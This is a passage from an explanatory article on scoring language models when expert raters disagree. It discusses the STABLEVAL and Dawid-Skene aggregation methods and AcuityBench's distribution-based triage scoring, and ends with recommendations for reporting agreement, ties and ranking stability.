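Here $\gamma_{ic}$ is the estimated probability that label $c$ is correct for item $i$, and $v(c)$ is the credit for that label. A model's score is its average credit. In the earlier example of three raters, two called an output unsafe, but the Dawid-Skene model estimated only an 11% chance that they were right. If a safe output earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, the output gets 0 under majority vote, 1 under the most probable label, and 0.89 under expected credit.

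Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings that would not change much if a team had hired different raters. They repeatedly dropped some of the raters and measured how much the ranks changed.

| | MT-Bench | MSLR medical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Models or systems ranked | 6 | 6 |
| Responses | 960 | 39 |
| Raters | 65 | 2 |
| Average spread of ranks, majority vote | 0.259 | 0.503 |
| Average spread of ranks, Dawid-Skene labels | 0.223 | 0.503 |
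| Average spread of ranks, STABLEVAL | 0.197 | 0.587 |
| Final ranks that differ between majority vote and STABLEVAL | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

On MT-Bench, STABLEVAL gave the most stable ranking, but its final order was the same as a majority vote's. On the medical summaries, it changed most of the ranks and was less stable than a majority vote. Each system there had only four to eight responses, so those changes are weak evidence about which system is better. On two other datasets, the methods gave identical rankings, but each dataset had only two systems to compare.

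For MT-Bench, Bonagiri and colleagues converted experts' comparisons of paired replies into single labels, with a win counted as "correct", a tie as "partially correct" and a loss as "incorrect". A reply can beat a weak opponent and lose to a strong one, so some of the apparent disagreement probably comes from the choice of opponent rather than from the raters. When they counted ties as wins, GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook GPT-4 for first place, although the difference was too small to be meaningful. The treatment of ties affected the top of the ranking more than the choice between a majority vote and STABLEVAL did.

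Simulations with known answers also showed that large differences in score error need not change a ranking. When 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, the average squared error was 0.0084 for a majority vote and 0.0055 for STABLEVAL, but the majority vote ordered 98.8% of the models correctly and STABLEVAL 99.8%. Bonagiri and colleagues write that STABLEVAL consistently has a lower error than a majority vote, but with three labels per item, STABLEVAL's error was higher (0.0057, against 0.0048 for the majority vote).

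STABLEVAL assumes that raters make independent errors once the correct label is fixed, as Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge. If the raters instead share a misreading, the ranking could be wrong and still hardly change when some of them are dropped.

### Scoring against the spread of expert answers

Another approach drops the single label on disputed items and compares the model's answers with the full spread of expert answers. Work on correcting scores for disagreement goes back to Mitchell Gordon and colleagues' *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, cites that paper.

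AcuityBench uses the two approaches on different cases. A model reads a description of a medical problem and chooses one of four levels: stay at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). A panel of emergency physicians labeled 667 of the 914 cases, with five physicians assigned to each case. Linzmayer and colleagues classed 217 of these as ambiguous because the physicians' labels were far apart on average. The benchmark's other 697 cases are consensus cases, and the researchers score accuracy on the 527 that have a single correct level.

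For the ambiguous cases, they ask the model the same question five times and compare its answers with the physicians'. One of their measures is the Wasserstein distance:

$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{\ell \in \{A,B,C\}} \left| F_P(\ell) - F_Q(\ell) \right|$$

$F_P(\ell)$ is the share of the model's answers at level $\ell$ or a less urgent one, and $F_Q(\ell)$ is the same share for the physicians. Suppose two physicians choose B, two choose C and one chooses D, while the model always chooses C. The physicians' shares are 0 up to A, 0.4 up to B and 0.8 up to C. The model's are 0, 0 and 1. The distance is $|0 - 0| + |0 - 0.4| + |1 - 0.8| = 0.6$.

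This distance is the average number of levels the model's answers would have to move to match the physicians'. Unlike a measure that ignores the order of the levels, it penalises answers more the further they are from the physicians' on the urgency scale. A model that always chose D would have a distance of 1.2.

| Model | Accuracy on clear cases | Distance on ambiguous cases (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
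| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 0.899 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 0.957 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 0.816 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 0.816 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 0.925 |

Qwen 2.5 7B ranked tenth of the 12 models on accuracy but tied for first on distance. This illustrates the main objection to scoring against a distribution, that a model can match the experts' spread by making mistakes. Suppose raters are each 85% accurate on a yes-or-no question, so about 15% of the labels on every item are wrong. A model that gives the wrong answer 15% of the time matches that spread perfectly, so it scores better on distance than a model that is always right.

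The distances are also noisy, as Linzmayer and colleagues acknowledge, because each one compares about five physicians with five model answers. If opinions were spread evenly over the four levels, a model that drew its answers from exactly that spread would still have an average distance of about 0.66, and one that always answered B would average 1.0. The 12 models' distances all fall between those two figures, from 0.816 to 0.957, which makes the models hard to rank.

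Defenders can reply that a team should use the distribution only where the disagreement is legitimate, and score accuracy elsewhere. AcuityBench partly does this by separating the ambiguous cases. But it identifies them by the amount of disagreement, which could include error, and no physician labels the same case twice. A review of 20 of the most disputed cases provides better evidence. An emergency physician who was not on the panel agreed with its middle label in only six, which suggests that these cases are hard to settle even with careful attention.

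The review also points to a better test of whether a model understands uncertainty. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the panel's labels and asked it to explain what the disagreement depended on and to choose a level. In one case, the question was whether a person's unequal pupils were new after a head injury or had always been unequal. The reviewer rated the model's explanation 4 or 5 out of 5 in all 20 cases, even though they chose the same level as the model in only 10. A chatbot that can explain what the disagreement depends on is more useful than one that tells some users to stay at home and others to go to the emergency department in the same proportions as the physicians. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one reviewer and 20 selected cases.

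Models can also be too certain. When Linzmayer and colleagues pooled the answers of three leading models, more than half of the answers fell on one urgency level in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 8.3% for the physicians' answers. The pooled answers also leaned towards greater urgency by about a third of a level. A single measure of distance between the models' and physicians' answers would not distinguish too much certainty from too much caution.

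### What to publish instead of one agreement figure

Researchers who compare a model with people should report chance-corrected agreement for every pair of raters and between the model and each rater, all on the same items. They should also report how they handled ties and missing answers. In AcuityBench's check of its automatic judge, the two people agreed on 73.3% of replies when the researchers left out those that either person had marked "unclear", and on 64.4% when the researchers counted these as disagreements.

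The report also needs to give each model's accuracy on an independently checked sample, including items on which all the raters agreed. Without that sample, a reader can't tell whether a model that disagrees with the raters is the perfect model or a bad one.

Evaluations should report separate scores for agreed and disputed items, with the number of each. Physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, so a lead of a few points on a benchmark like that could come entirely from disputed labels. The direction of errors also matters. On AcuityBench's clear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini were almost equally accurate, at 79.3% and 78.0%. But a hospital would probably not regard them as interchangeable, because Gemini underestimated the urgency in 2.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini did so in 16.5%.

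A ranking should come with evidence of how easily it changes. The team can recalculate it with different raters, different items and more than one way of combining labels, then report how often each pair of models switches order. When Linzmayer and colleagues removed the cases taken from Reddit, GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) recommends simulating how rater disagreement affects the evaluation's chosen measure, because results with the same agreement score can differ greatly in reliability.

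If the report scores models against a distribution of labels, it should include the distance a second panel of experts would get, so readers can see how much of a model's distance is sampling noise. It should also publish the individual labels where privacy allows, so readers who doubt the majority vote can combine them another way and see whether the same model still comes first.
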